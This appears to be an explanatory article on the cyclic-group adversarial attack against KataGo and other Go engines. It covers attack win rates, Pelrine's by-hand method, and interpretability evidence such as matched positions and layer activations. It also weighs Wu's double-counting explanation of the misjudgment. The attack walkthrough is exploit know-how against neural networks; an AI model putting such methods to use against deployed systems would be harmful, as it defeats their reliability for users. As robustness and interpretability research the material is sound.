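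After KataGo began to train on cyclic groups, its developer David Wu reported in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, from early 2023, that the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the capture. Wu expected the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over several more rounds of training, and thought that an attacker who started far enough ahead of the capture could still win. Later attacks partly support his view. Another page of *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues trained one that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

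### Carrying out the attack by hand

A person can carry out this attack without a computer. In the plan Pelrine drew from the adversary's games, the attacker first sets up a small group and gets the engine to surround it. The attacker then surrounds the engine's loop from outside and makes the capture certain before the engine defends. Throughout, the attacker needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine lost only one of fifteen games against JBXKata005, the KataGo bot on KGS. In that game, Pelrine still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

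In one win, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits per move and a newer network that its developer had trained for a tournament. Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the loop, and it did. Pelrine had closed the outer ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that corner could escape.

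In a game against JBXKata005, the bot's loop was beyond saving at move 189 but still had several liberties. Pelrine captured it at move 237, and the bot resigned only then. A human player would probably have given up, or at least begun looking for complications, dozens of moves earlier.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a top professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. The extra stones made the first step harder, because the bot already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted to place the inner group. At move 141 Pelrine's encirclement was complete but had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made two eyes or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

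A memorised sequence of moves would have been useless in that game because the handicap changes the opening completely. Pelrine followed a strategy and adapted it to the position. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best engines by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. The article doesn't mention loops.

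Other players have used cyclic attacks successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A reply in RobertJasiek's thread mentions a success by a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club amateur. In the other forum thread, one player beat a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts a move, well below the level Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. Another got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game because they paid too little attention to the rest of the board.

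## What breaking the loop changes in KataGo's judgment and activations

The groups KataGo loses in these games form closed loops, but they are also very large, enclose enemy stones, and are surrounded by more enemy stones. Any of these features could be misleading the network, and we can't tell which from the games alone. We can find out by opening the loop, changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether KataGo's judgment changes.

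### Opening a loop without freeing the stones inside

Taking a stone out of a loop opens it, but this may also give the interior group a way out, and then the position really is different. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in early 2023, Wu pointed out that a *crosscut* avoids the problem. In a crosscut, two black stones and two white stones fill a two-by-two square, with each pair on opposite corners. Diagonal contact doesn't connect stones, so neither pair forms a chain, and there is no empty point for anyone to slip through. Here is a toy example, with Black as X and White as O:

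```
       closed                      open
.  .  .  .  .  .  .       .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  X  X  X  X  X  .       .  X  X  X  X  X  .
.  X  .  .  .  X  .       .  X  .  .  .  X  .
.  X  .  O  .  X  .       .  X  .  O  .  X  .
.  X  .  .  O  X  .       .  X  .  .  O  X  .
.  X  X  X  X  X  O       .  X  X  X  X  O  O
.  .  .  .  .  O  .       .  .  .  .  .  O  .
```

The boards differ by one stone, at the bottom right corner of the ring. Black has a closed loop on the left board, but on the right White holds that corner, which leaves Black with a long bent chain whose two ends touch only diagonally. The white stones inside are equally shut in on both boards, and Black's chain has 25 liberties on each, 18 outside and seven inside, so a person counting liberties would treat the two boards alike.

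Wu described three types of position. In type A, the stones around the enclosed group link back to themselves in a loop. In types B and C, they enclose a group in the same way but don't link back. KataGo consistently misjudged positions like A but had no trouble with positions like B and C. Wu also looked at many positions in which the adversary was fooling KataGo, and the misjudgment went away when an edit broke the loop, even if the edit preserved the other features that matter in play.

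If enclosure were the cause, KataGo should have misjudged B and C as well. Group size is also an unlikely cause, since opening a loop barely changes it. Wu's tests were informal, and he didn't report the number of positions or any win estimates. But nobody knows the program better than Wu, and anyone can repeat the test because KataGo's networks are public.

One participant in the discussion doubted that loops could be the whole story, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties. This is a reasonable worry. In a cyclic group, some of the liberties lie inside the loop, where the interior group may share them, and shared liberties make a capturing race harder to count. Perhaps KataGo just handles those badly. Wu thought the same fact pointed the other way. If KataGo copes with interior liberties when there is no large loop, and fails when there is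 one, then the loop makes the difference. The result also didn't depend on where the liberties were:

| | Most liberties outside | Most liberties shared with the enclosed group |
|---|---|---|
| Loop closed (case A) | KataGo misjudges | KataGo misjudges |
| Loop not closed (cases B and C) | KataGo judges correctly | KataGo judges correctly |

The reply answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show what KataGo gets wrong about a loop. KataGo could be misjudging the number of liberties, the number of eyes, or simply whether the group is safe.

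Wu also tried loop positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, and all three misjudged them badly. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so the error can occur without KataGo's extra inputs for liberties and ladders.

### Matched positions

Wang and colleagues made the comparison more carefully with three minimal pairs, plus a fourth pair as a control:

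| Source of the position | Difference between the two boards | The looped group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves available | Two adjacent stones change colour, which closes or breaks the loop | Dead |
| A game between one of the researchers and KataGo | One stone changes colour, which closes or breaks the loop | Dead |
| Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point, which closes the loop or leaves a gap | Alive |
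| Control, from the same adversary game | The most recent move differs, but the loop is broken on both boards | No closed loop |

In each of the three minimal pairs, both boards have the same living groups, liberty counts and best next moves, and the same player is winning. The score is also the same, except in the pair from the researcher's game, where it may differ by a point.

Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently in the hand-built pair and in the pair from the researcher's game. In both pairs, the looped group cannot be saved and KataGo is losing. KataGo's network receives exact flags for chains with one, two or three liberties. Because the liberty counts match, these flags can't explain the difference, so it must arise in the network's own calculations.

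Wang and colleagues describe the change in evaluation as dramatic but give no percentages. Tseng and colleagues give percentages for a similar pair of positions, but for a Go program they trained with a vision transformer, an architecture KataGo doesn't use. They built an 11-by-11 position in which Black is winning. With the loop closed and 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With the loop still closed, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate from 79.9% to 6.5%.

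The researchers chose only a handful of pairs, by hand. A better test would break the loops in a few hundred positions from the adversary's games by a fixed rule, and measure how often the estimate changed and by how much. So far, the evidence that the effect is general comes mostly from Wu's informal testing. But that testing agrees with the matched pairs, and it is hard to think of another feature that would change every time a single stone breaks a loop.

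A loop is enough to make KataGo misjudge a position it would otherwise judge correctly, but KataGo also misjudges some large groups that contain no loop. When KataGo played without search, the adversary from an earlier stage of training beat it by capturing huge groups, most of them not cyclic. Wang and colleagues also list a known weakness of Go programs: in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly, they fail to detect that a very large group is one or two moves from capture. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce that problem.

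### How complete the loop has to be

KataGo can misjudge a group even before the loop is closed. In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo missed its last chance at move 189, when its loop was still one stone short. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats a loop with one stone missing as a loop.

This result differs from the minimal pairs, where changing a single stone fixes the error, probably because of what is in the gap. An enemy stone blocks the loop in both the hand-built pair and the pair from the researcher's game, whereas the gap in a near-loop is empty and KataGo may be able to fill it whenever it needs to. Go players treat stones as connected if the opponent can't cut them apart, even if they don't touch, and treating them this way would also help a network predict which groups will survive.

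A later attack supports this. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that had already gone through nine rounds of training against cyclic attacks. The loops in its games contained *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap:

```
X  .  X
X  .  X
```

If White plays in one half of the gap, Black plays in the other half and connects, so White can't separate the pairs. The adversary left many of its own stones in atari, surrounded the loop and then threatened to split one of the joints. KataGo should have captured one of the stones in atari, but it connected the joint, and the adversary captured the entire loop on the next move. The attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo misjudged these loops even though some of their stones were linked only across open gaps.

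### How large the loop has to be

KataGo should judge small loops correctly. The stones around a one-point eye usually form a ring, and Wu notes that such rings are extremely common in training and that a few layers are enough to recognize them. If KataGo misjudged them, it could hardly play at all. The error must begin somewhere between an eye and a loop that fills a quarter of the board, but there seems to be no published measurement of where. Loops that work in attacks give a rough idea of the size needed. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries mostly built its loop around the outline of a six-by-six square, which takes 20 stones.

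The results on small boards fit with this. The original cyclic adversary formed loops, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12. If its wins had come from some other weakness, there would be no obvious reason for them to stop at the same size as the loops. Later adversaries had different limits. Against opponents using 512 visits, the final adversary from the nine rounds of training started winning at 11 by 11, and the one that relied on bamboo joints needed 15 by 15. The first of these favoured a very small interior group, which leaves more room for everything else. Some of these adversaries also won on 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, but in ordinary games where they had Black and a favourable komi.

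KataGo may misjudge loops on smaller boards too, even though they are harder to exploit there. An attacker needs space for an interior group, a loop around it, a safe ring of stones around the loop, and enough territory elsewhere to win. A 9-by-9 board hardly has room for all this if the loop has 20 stones. The original adversary also trained less on small boards, with only 11% of its training games on boards of 11 by 11 or smaller, compared with 35% on the full board. And KataGo is close to perfect on the smallest boards. Its developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo can list most of the best opening lines. The vision transformer misjudged a loop in the hand-built 11-by-11 position, which shows that a strong program can make this mistake on a smaller board.

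### Where the activations diverge

The matched positions show when the error happens. To find where in the network it happens, Wang and colleagues compared *activations*, the numbers each layer computes for a given position. The 2022 network has 256 channels for each of the board's 361 points, so a single layer produces 92,416 activations. The researchers recorded them at the input layer (numbered 1), in each of the 40 blocks (numbered 2 to 41) and at the end. They used no search, so any difference comes from the network itself.

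They first kept the position fixed and changed the network. They used nine checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, spaced roughly 210 to 285 million training steps apart, with the 2022 network in the middle. The last two, checkpoints 559 and 580, came after KataGo's developer began including loop positions in a small fraction of the training games, and they judged some of those positions better. The other six had only ordinary training, so they show how much a network changes over a similar period without loop positions.

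Let $a_{\ell,c,p}$ be the activation of the 2022 network in layer $\ell$, channel $c$ and point $p$, and let $a'_{\ell,c,p}$ be the same activation in another checkpoint. One of the measures was

$$D_\ell=\frac{\max_{c,p}\,\lvert a'_{\ell,c,p}-a_{\ell,c,p}\rvert}{\max_{c,p}\,\lvert a_{\ell,c,p}\rvert}$$

This is the largest difference anywhere in the layer, divided by the layer's largest activation. Activations grow as they pass through the network, so without this division, later layers would seem to differ more just because their numbers are bigger.

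On the loop position from the researcher's game, all the checkpoints stayed close to the 2022 network up to about layer 11. After that, checkpoint 580 gradually diverged, with a clear difference at around layer 16 and an especially strong one from layers 21 and 22. Because a single outlier can determine a maximum, Wang and colleagues also averaged the differences over the board within each channel before taking the maximum. By that measure, the checkpoints had a similar pattern up to layer 21, and then the two loop-trained checkpoints diverged from the rest.

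Checkpoint 580 differed from the 2022 network more than checkpoint 559 did. It had trained on about 140 million positions since loops first entered the training data, compared with about 70 million for checkpoint 559. Two checkpoints are too few to establish that the difference grows with more of this training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the misjudgment happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the matched positions, because these curves come from one loop position, with no matching curve for an ordinary one. The last two checkpoints may have changed in ways that have little to do with loops. A difference can also start small and grow from layer to layer, so it may become obvious well after the layer where it began.

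### Two channels at layer 26

On the same loop position, two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board between the 2022 network and checkpoint 580. The difference was clearest in the channels labeled M4 and K15 in the researchers' plot of the layer.

Wang and colleagues then kept the network fixed and changed the position. In the 2022 network, the same channels stood out when they compared the closed and broken loops from the researcher's game. These channels also stood out in the hand-built pair, but with the opposite sign, because the sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is. At layer 25, however, the activations were still fairly similar.

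Breaking a loop and training a network on loops affected the same few channels, even though the two operations are very different and could have affected different ones. This overlap is the study's best evidence that M4 and K15 are connected to the error.

These channels change across the whole board, even though the loop covers only part of it. A 3-by-3 layer moves information by one point, so it couldn't spread a local difference over all 361 points in a single block. Global pooling could, because it sends board-wide averages and maximums back to every point. M4 and K15 may therefore hold some summary of the whole position rather than a fact about particular stones.

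Changing any stone will alter some activations, so the comparison needs a control. In the control pair, the loop was already broken on both boards, and M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual, which means they don't simply respond to any small edit.

In the minimal pair from the adversary's game, where the looped group is alive, M4 and K15 stood out again but more faintly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the group is safe anyway, so the false impression of safety adds less. But the signal might also be faint because KataGo treats the open version as a loop too. Unlike the open versions in the other two pairs, this one has a gap that KataGo could still fill, and KataGo seems to treat some near-loops as loops.

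A simpler explanation for everything M4 and K15 do is that they carry the network's estimate of who is ahead. This estimate would apply to the whole board, and its sign would depend on whose turn it is. Breaking a loop around a doomed group would change it, because KataGo's evaluation changes. It would hardly change in the control pair, or in the pair with the living group, where KataGo is winning with or without the loop. If this is right, M4 and K15 would respond just as strongly to an ordinary position in which one stone decides whether a big group lives, but the study includes no such test.

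Wang and colleagues caution that the checkpoints begin to diverge well before layer 26, so the problem may start earlier and only show most strongly in these channels. The study found a correlate of the error, but it doesn't show what the network calculates about a loop, or that M4 and K15 cause the wrong estimate.

### What probes and interventions would add

Researchers have two standard ways to go further. They can train a *probe*, a small model that tries to predict some fact from a network's activations, to see whether the network holds that information. They can also make an *intervention*, changing the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

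Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They wanted to know whether the network plans ahead. For every square of the 8-by-8 board, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each question had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The probe gives answer $k$ the score

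$$s_k=w_k^{\top}g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 activations at the square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. A probe this simple has only 160 weights and can't do much planning of its own. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. The network had therefore worked out something about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

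To test whether the network used this information, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. If those activations guided the network's play, it should now have taken the long route. This is how often it did, compared with random weights of similar size:

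| Layer | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights are an important comparison because crude interference sometimes pushed the network off the short route. The probe weights did so much more often.

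A researcher could train a probe on KataGo's activations in ordinary positions to predict how many liberties a chain has, then apply it to the minimal pairs. If the predicted number jumped when the loop closed, while the true number stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of overcounting. If the prediction stayed correct and only the ownership output was wrong, the mistake would have to be elsewhere. The probe should use chains with at least four liberties, since the input flags already give the exact number below that. Eyes might be easier to start with, because it mostly matters whether a group has none, one or two. With liberties, the network may track something closer to fighting liberties than to literal ones, and fighting liberties are hard to express as a single number.

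A successful probe would not show that the network uses the information it holds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes holding information from using it and treats interventions as stronger evidence of use. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gives an example from the board game Hex, where researchers found that a program encoded which parts of the board no longer mattered but still played there.

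The natural intervention for KataGo is *activation patching*, which would involve running the network on both boards of a minimal pair, copying M4 and K15 from the open-loop run into the closed-loop run, and checking whether KataGo stops rating the loop as safe. Copying a few other channels would show whether the effect is specific to these two. If M4 and K15 only record who is ahead, the patch might correct the win estimate but leave the ownership prediction for the loop unchanged. Repeating the patch at earlier layers would help find where the error starts.

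Haoxing Du has used patching to study how Leela Zero judges ladders. In the same discussion as Wu, Du wrote that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. Du still thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works.

Patching would show which activations matter, but not how the network computes them. That would require reading the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) did this for part of a Sokoban network. It found channels that store planned moves, and weights that extend a plan square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the plan and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. A similar account of KataGo would describe what signal each layer passes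 along a chain of stones and what happens when that signal returns to where it started.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined how a Go network represents liberties, eyes or loops. Some recent work uses KataGo's activations for other purposes. *TReC* (2026) uses them to measure how similar the effects of different moves are, and *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) feeds them to a language model that predicts human players' moves. KataGo's newer networks have different numbers of blocks and channels from the 2022 network, so anyone extending the study to them would first have to find the counterparts of M4 and K15.

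## The double-counting explanation

Nobody has worked out from KataGo's weights how the network decides that a group is safe. But Wu has proposed a method that this kind of network could easily learn, and that would fail on large loops but work almost everywhere else. In the LessWrong discussion, Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only from a point to its neighbours. The natural way for such a network to count liberties would be to pass partial counts along the stones, adding to them at each step.

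### Passing counts along a chain

For example, a stone in the middle of a horizontal row might have one liberty of its own, above it. If a partial count of 3 arrives from the east and a partial count of 1 from the west, the network sends 3 + 1 = 4 on to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 on to the east. The total at the stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the number of liberties of the whole row.

In symbols, let $l(i)$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $N(i)$ be the stones of the same colour that touch it. All messages start at zero. At each step, the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ becomes

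$$m(i\to j)=l(i)+\sum_{k\in N(i),\;k\neq j}m(k\to i)$$

and the count at stone $i$ is

$$c(i)=l(i)+\sum_{k\in N(i)}m(k\to i)$$

Wu described the scheme in words, and this is just the simplest way to write it down. Nobody has found this formula inside KataGo.

Leaving $j$ out of the first sum stops a count from going straight back to the stone it came from. If the chain is a *tree*, meaning that it branches but never closes on itself, this is enough to ensure that each branch is counted only once. Cutting the link between $i$ and $j$ would split the tree in two, and the message from $i$ to $j$ settles at the number of liberties on $i$'s side of the cut. The messages stop changing once counts have arrived from every tip.

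Convolutional networks can learn to pass information step by step when this helps with their task. In *GoNN*, a collection of early experiments that Wu published under the name lightvector, networks with only three or four blocks were trained directly to identify ladders. They could follow ladders for about ten points, close to the furthest that so few layers can reach. Near that limit they became less certain, giving a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70% instead of more than 95%. A real network's liberty counts would probably also blur with distance, so KataGo is unlikely to contain exact whole-number counts.

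### A line and a ring

Suppose a chain has sixteen stones and eight liberties. Every second stone touches one liberty, which no other stone touches. The table shows the counts the formula gives when the chain is an open line and when the same stones form a ring. These counts illustrate the hypothesis and were not measured in KataGo.

| Steps | Line, at the end furthest from a liberty | Line, at the eighth stone from that end | Ring, at any stone |
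|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 or 9 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 15 or 16 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 or 17 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 or 33 |

On the line, every stone reaches the correct count of 8 liberties by step 15 and stays there. On the ring, the count keeps rising. After $t$ steps, it covers the stone itself and $t$ stones in each direction, or $2t+1$ in all. After seven steps, that is 15 of the 16 stones, all but the one on the far side. After eight steps, or half a lap, the total is 17 because the far stone is counted from both directions. If that stone has a liberty, the liberty count is now 9, one too many. By step 32, the counting has gone round the ring twice in each direction, which gives 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 liberties, plus one more if the stone itself has a liberty.

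The network can't avoid this just by stopping early, because the end of the line needs 15 steps to get the right answer, while the ring starts to go wrong at step 8. KataGo has a fixed number of layers, so its counts can't grow forever, and because each layer has its own weights, training could weaken the messages in the later ones. But the 2022 network had forty blocks, enough for messages to travel twice around a 20-stone loop in each direction, even at one step per block.

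An ordinary program solves the problem by remembering which stones it has already visited. Wu contrasts two definitions of a liberty count. The first is the number of distinct empty points next to a group, which is mathematically cleaner. The second is a running sum along the stones that never turns straight back, which is easier to compute because it needs less memory. The two agree on any group without a large loop. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to search a network of linked items and forget to mark the ones already visited. Such code is shorter and works until the links form a loop.

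The formula closely resembles *belief propagation*, a method for computing probabilities in a system of linked variables. Each variable sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence from everywhere else. The results are exact if the links form a tree. If they form a loop, evidence can return to its source and be counted again as if it were new, which tends to make the results overconfident. Engineers still use belief propagation on systems with loops, notably to correct errors in digital messages, because evidence usually weakens as it travels, so a long loop causes little error. A liberty count doesn't weaken, so each trip around the loop adds the full number again.

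### Where the simple formula fails

KataGo cannot be using this formula literally, because the formula miscounts the liberties of shapes that come up in every game, and a network that made this mistake would play Go very badly. Four stones in a two-by-two square, with open space all around, form a tiny loop and have eight liberties, two next to each stone. The formula gives 6 after one step, 10 after two, and four more at every step after that. In a larger solid block the count would rise even faster, because each stone would pass on messages from several neighbours at once.

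Wu answers that small loops are common in training and easy for a few layers to recognize, so the network could learn corrections for them without learning one for large loops. This is plausible, but it doesn't specify the loop size at which the corrections should stop working, so almost any threshold would fit the hypothesis.

Counting is also harder when one empty point touches two stones of the same chain, as point c does in the opening three-stone example. Wu's version of the running sum includes a penalty for such points. The network could also count c as half a liberty for each stone, which gives 2½ + 2 + 2½ = 7. Here a single 3-by-3 square is enough to establish that both stones belong to the same chain. But if two arms of a long chain meet at an empty point, the link between them may be far away, and the network would need distant information to determine whether the penalty applies.

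The strict formula also fails to explain KataGo's errors on loops with gaps. It passes counts only between stones that touch, so it would treat a loop with one stone missing as a bent line and count it almost correctly. But KataGo misjudges some of these loops, as well as loops that rely on bamboo joints. To explain these errors, the counts would have to cross any gap that the opponent can't exploit, which is plausible if the network treats securely linked chains as one group.

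KataGo also gets liberty flags as input, and in 2019 Wu thought that such inputs fixed the problem. In the forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu wrote that neural networks struggle to count the liberties of large groups. Leela Zero, which gets no liberty counts, had blind spots in such positions. Wu wrote that with liberty counts as input, blind spots for liberty shortages went away entirely, "at least as far as I can tell". The later attacks showed that this was too optimistic.

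Rémi Coulom, the developer of the Go program Crazy Stone, had been more cautious a year earlier in *Crazy Stone is back* (Álvaro and others, 2018), an exchange on a computer Go mailing list. He reported that a 20-layer network still had difficulty with very long chains. Giving the network liberty counts and chain sizes solved only a small part of the problem, because liberty counts alone are not enough to work out a capturing race.

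### Evidence for a pile of heuristics

Wu's 2019 description of the difficult groups fits poorly with the double-counting hypothesis. Wu called them large and "often sea-urchin-like", and a sea urchin's spines are branches, which the formula handles correctly. If Leela Zero misjudged large groups of this shape, it can't have had a reliable method even for trees.

Issue 877 in Leela Zero's public bug tracker provides further evidence. It collects positions in which the program couldn't determine that a large group was in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. A group in atari has only one liberty, so this is about the simplest liberty problem there is. A player in the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* posted a similar case, in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% and overlooked the danger of filling its own liberty. Raising the search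 to 10,000 playouts didn't help.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, argues that a Go network "had better have the concept" of a group's liberties, whatever the group's size and shape. Replying to that study, Wu cited issue 877 as a sign that networks don't learn a general, correct method. Wu thinks they learn heuristics on top of heuristics, which work almost all the time. There are a huge number of unusual positions, and training doesn't correct the network's errors in all of them because many hardly ever come up.

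This view doesn't rule out double counting, but it reduces its role. Message passing might be the main heuristic among several, accurate for most groups and supplemented by the others. The large loop would then be a case where the main heuristic fails badly and no other heuristic corrects the error. Leela Zero is also an imperfect guide to KataGo, which receives flags that directly mark chains in atari.

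### What the network might be counting

Wu, an expert player, expects a network to focus on fighting liberties, the number of moves a capture would realistically take, rather than literal liberties. Suppose a black group has two liberties, one inside an eye and one outside. A white stone placed on the outside liberty would be in atari unless White first makes a connecting move nearby. White has to connect, fill the outside liberty and then play in the eye, so the group has three fighting liberties.

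A group may have four fighting liberties in a race against one opponent group and six against another, because some of White's preparatory moves are necessary only in the second race. If a ko is involved, no whole number describes the situation properly, since the count depends on who wins the ko. A network that tracked all this would store several inexact quantities, and someone looking inside it for a single exact liberty count could easily miss them.

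On a loop, double counting will inflate any quantity that the network builds up by adding local contributions along a group, whether those contributions are whole liberties, approach moves or fractions. If the network instead passed along only the largest value so far, going round the loop a second time would change nothing.

### Counting eyes twice

Wu considers eyes a better place to look for the error than liberties. In an earlier forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu described the suspected algorithm as starting anywhere on a group and walking along it in every direction, counting eyes or liberties until each direction ends. If the total is two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network rates the group as safe. On a large loop the walk never ends, so it counts the same eyes repeatedly.

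Even a small error in counting eyes is decisive. If a single eye is next to one stone of the sixteen-stone ring, and the same formula is applied to eyes instead of liberties, the stone on the far side has a count of two after eight steps because the eye reaches it from both directions. After sixteen steps, every stone in the ring has a count of at least two. Nearly every group with two eyes in the training data is alive, whatever surrounds it, so the network would likely predict survival with near certainty.

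Overcounted liberties have a less clear effect. A count of 32 instead of 8 would matter a great deal in a capturing race. But the looped group will die however many liberties it has if it has no eyes and all the surrounding groups have two. The network also learns little in training about what an impossibly high liberty count means, and different networks might respond to one differently. Wu's experiments with several networks suggested that the same misjudgment happens with eyes.

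The eye version also helps to explain why KataGo's exact flags don't prevent the error. A group with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties has exactly two liberties and is permanently alive, so a flag for two liberties is consistent with a false count of two eyes. Only a flag for one liberty would contradict that count, because a chain in atari can't have two eyes. This would fit the games in which KataGo's estimate collapses just one move before the capture, although by then the search can also find the capture by itself.

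A loop with no eyes is harder to explain this way, because counting zero twice still gives zero. The network would have to add up partial eyes, such as places where an eye is likely but not certain. This is possible, since the network must estimate the value of unfinished eyes in most fights. But the matched positions in the last section don't settle whether it does this, because they keep the status of every group the same without varying the number of eyes on the loop.

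### How rare large loops are

The other half of Wu's explanation is that training put little pressure on the network to correct the error. Wu estimates that large loops whose stones aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and tends to make the Go news. A simple method that fails only on these groups would be right in more than 99.9% of games. A method that also worked on loops would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

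Even in those rare games, the simple method often gives the right answer by luck. A *false eye* is a point where two chains of a group meet without touching. Ordinarily, the opponent can put one of the chains in atari and force the owner to fill the point. But if the group loops round and the same two chains meet again at a second such point, each chain has a liberty at both. The opponent can then fill neither, and the group, called a *two-headed dragon*, lives. A network that counted two eyes here would be right, even if it had counted one of them twice.

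The 0.1% figure is a guess based mostly on human games, but KataGo learns from games it plays against itself. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that KataGo had played more than 50 million training games by 2022, so 0.1% would be more than 50,000 games. The argument therefore has to be that loops were rare relative to everything else the network was learning, not that none appeared in training.

KataGo's developer, Wu, later tested this indirectly by starting some training games, 0.08% according to Wang and colleagues, from positions with loops. Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's predictions within two months, and concluded that natural loops must have been much rarer than the added ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wu had chosen the added positions for their instructive value, and the network may learn much less from a natural game with a loop.

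Wu put the chance that this account is qualitatively right at more than 70%. That estimate is for the general idea that a convolutional network and a shortage of examples together cause the error, even if the details are wrong or other effects contribute, and not for the formula above. In another comment, Wu said the hypothesis had no explicit evidence or confirmation. Wu also made the estimate before *Adversarial policies in Go* reported that variants of the attack beat a vision transformer.

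### What the hypothesis predicts

Wu's account has several consequences that researchers can check:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Opening a large loop removes the error, even when play is otherwise unaffected | Wu's informal tests and the matched positions agree |
| Small loops cause no trouble | KataGo's strength implies this, but there seems to be no measurement of where the trouble starts |
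| Other convolutional networks trained by self-play make the same error | Wu found it in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo |
| More loops in the training data reduce the error | Wu saw large changes within two months |
| The network rates looped groups as too safe, not too weak | This is true in the attacks, but attackers look for errors of this kind |
| The network's internal count for a loop is too high | No published measurement |
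| One extra liberty or eye changes the network's judgment more on a loop than on an open chain | No published test |
| On larger loops, the error starts in later layers | No comparison across sizes |

There is a little more evidence for the third prediction. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the team that trained the adversary pointed to a video in which two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also misjudge positions with loops. This suggests that the error is widespread, though misjudging a test position doesn't prove that anyone could beat these programs from the start of a game.

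The predictions that researchers have confirmed are only about loops, so they would also hold if the network rated closed loops as safe for some reason other than double-counting. The probes described in the last section would test for double-counting directly.

Another test needs only positions and win estimates. It would add liberties one at a time to a closed loop and to a matching open chain, and compare how the estimates change. In the sixteen-stone example, after 32 steps, an extra liberty raises the count by one on the line and by at least four on the ring, so the estimates for the ring should change much more sharply. The loops would need to start with very few liberties, because a network that already rates a group as certainly safe can't raise its estimate. Wu built some suitable positions by hand for KataGo's training, in sets where the same looped group has different numbers of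 liberties or eyes.

Changing how the network moves information would also be informative. In 2018, Wu and Coulom each tried *chain pooling*, an operation that combines the values at all the stones of a chain in one step. A pooled sum includes every stone exactly once, whatever the shape of the chain. If double counting causes the error, a network with such a layer should judge solid loops much better. Wu found that chain pooling solved the problem of moving information over long distances between solidly connected stones, but Coulom's network ran at about half its former speed, and neither developer adopted it. They didn't mention loops in their messages. Chain pooling wouldn't help much with loops held together by bamboo joints, since those consist of several chains.

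### Other explanations of the same errors

The most serious alternative to double counting is that the network associates closed loops with safety. Most of the loops in KataGo's training were either small rings around eyes or large groups that were alive anyway, including two-headed dragons. A network could learn from them that a group which closes on itself usually survives, without counting anything. This would explain why a single stone changes the evaluation so much, why other programs make the same error, and why training on doomed loops helps. The main difference from double counting is that, under this explanation, the number of liberties or eyes on the loop shouldn't matter much.

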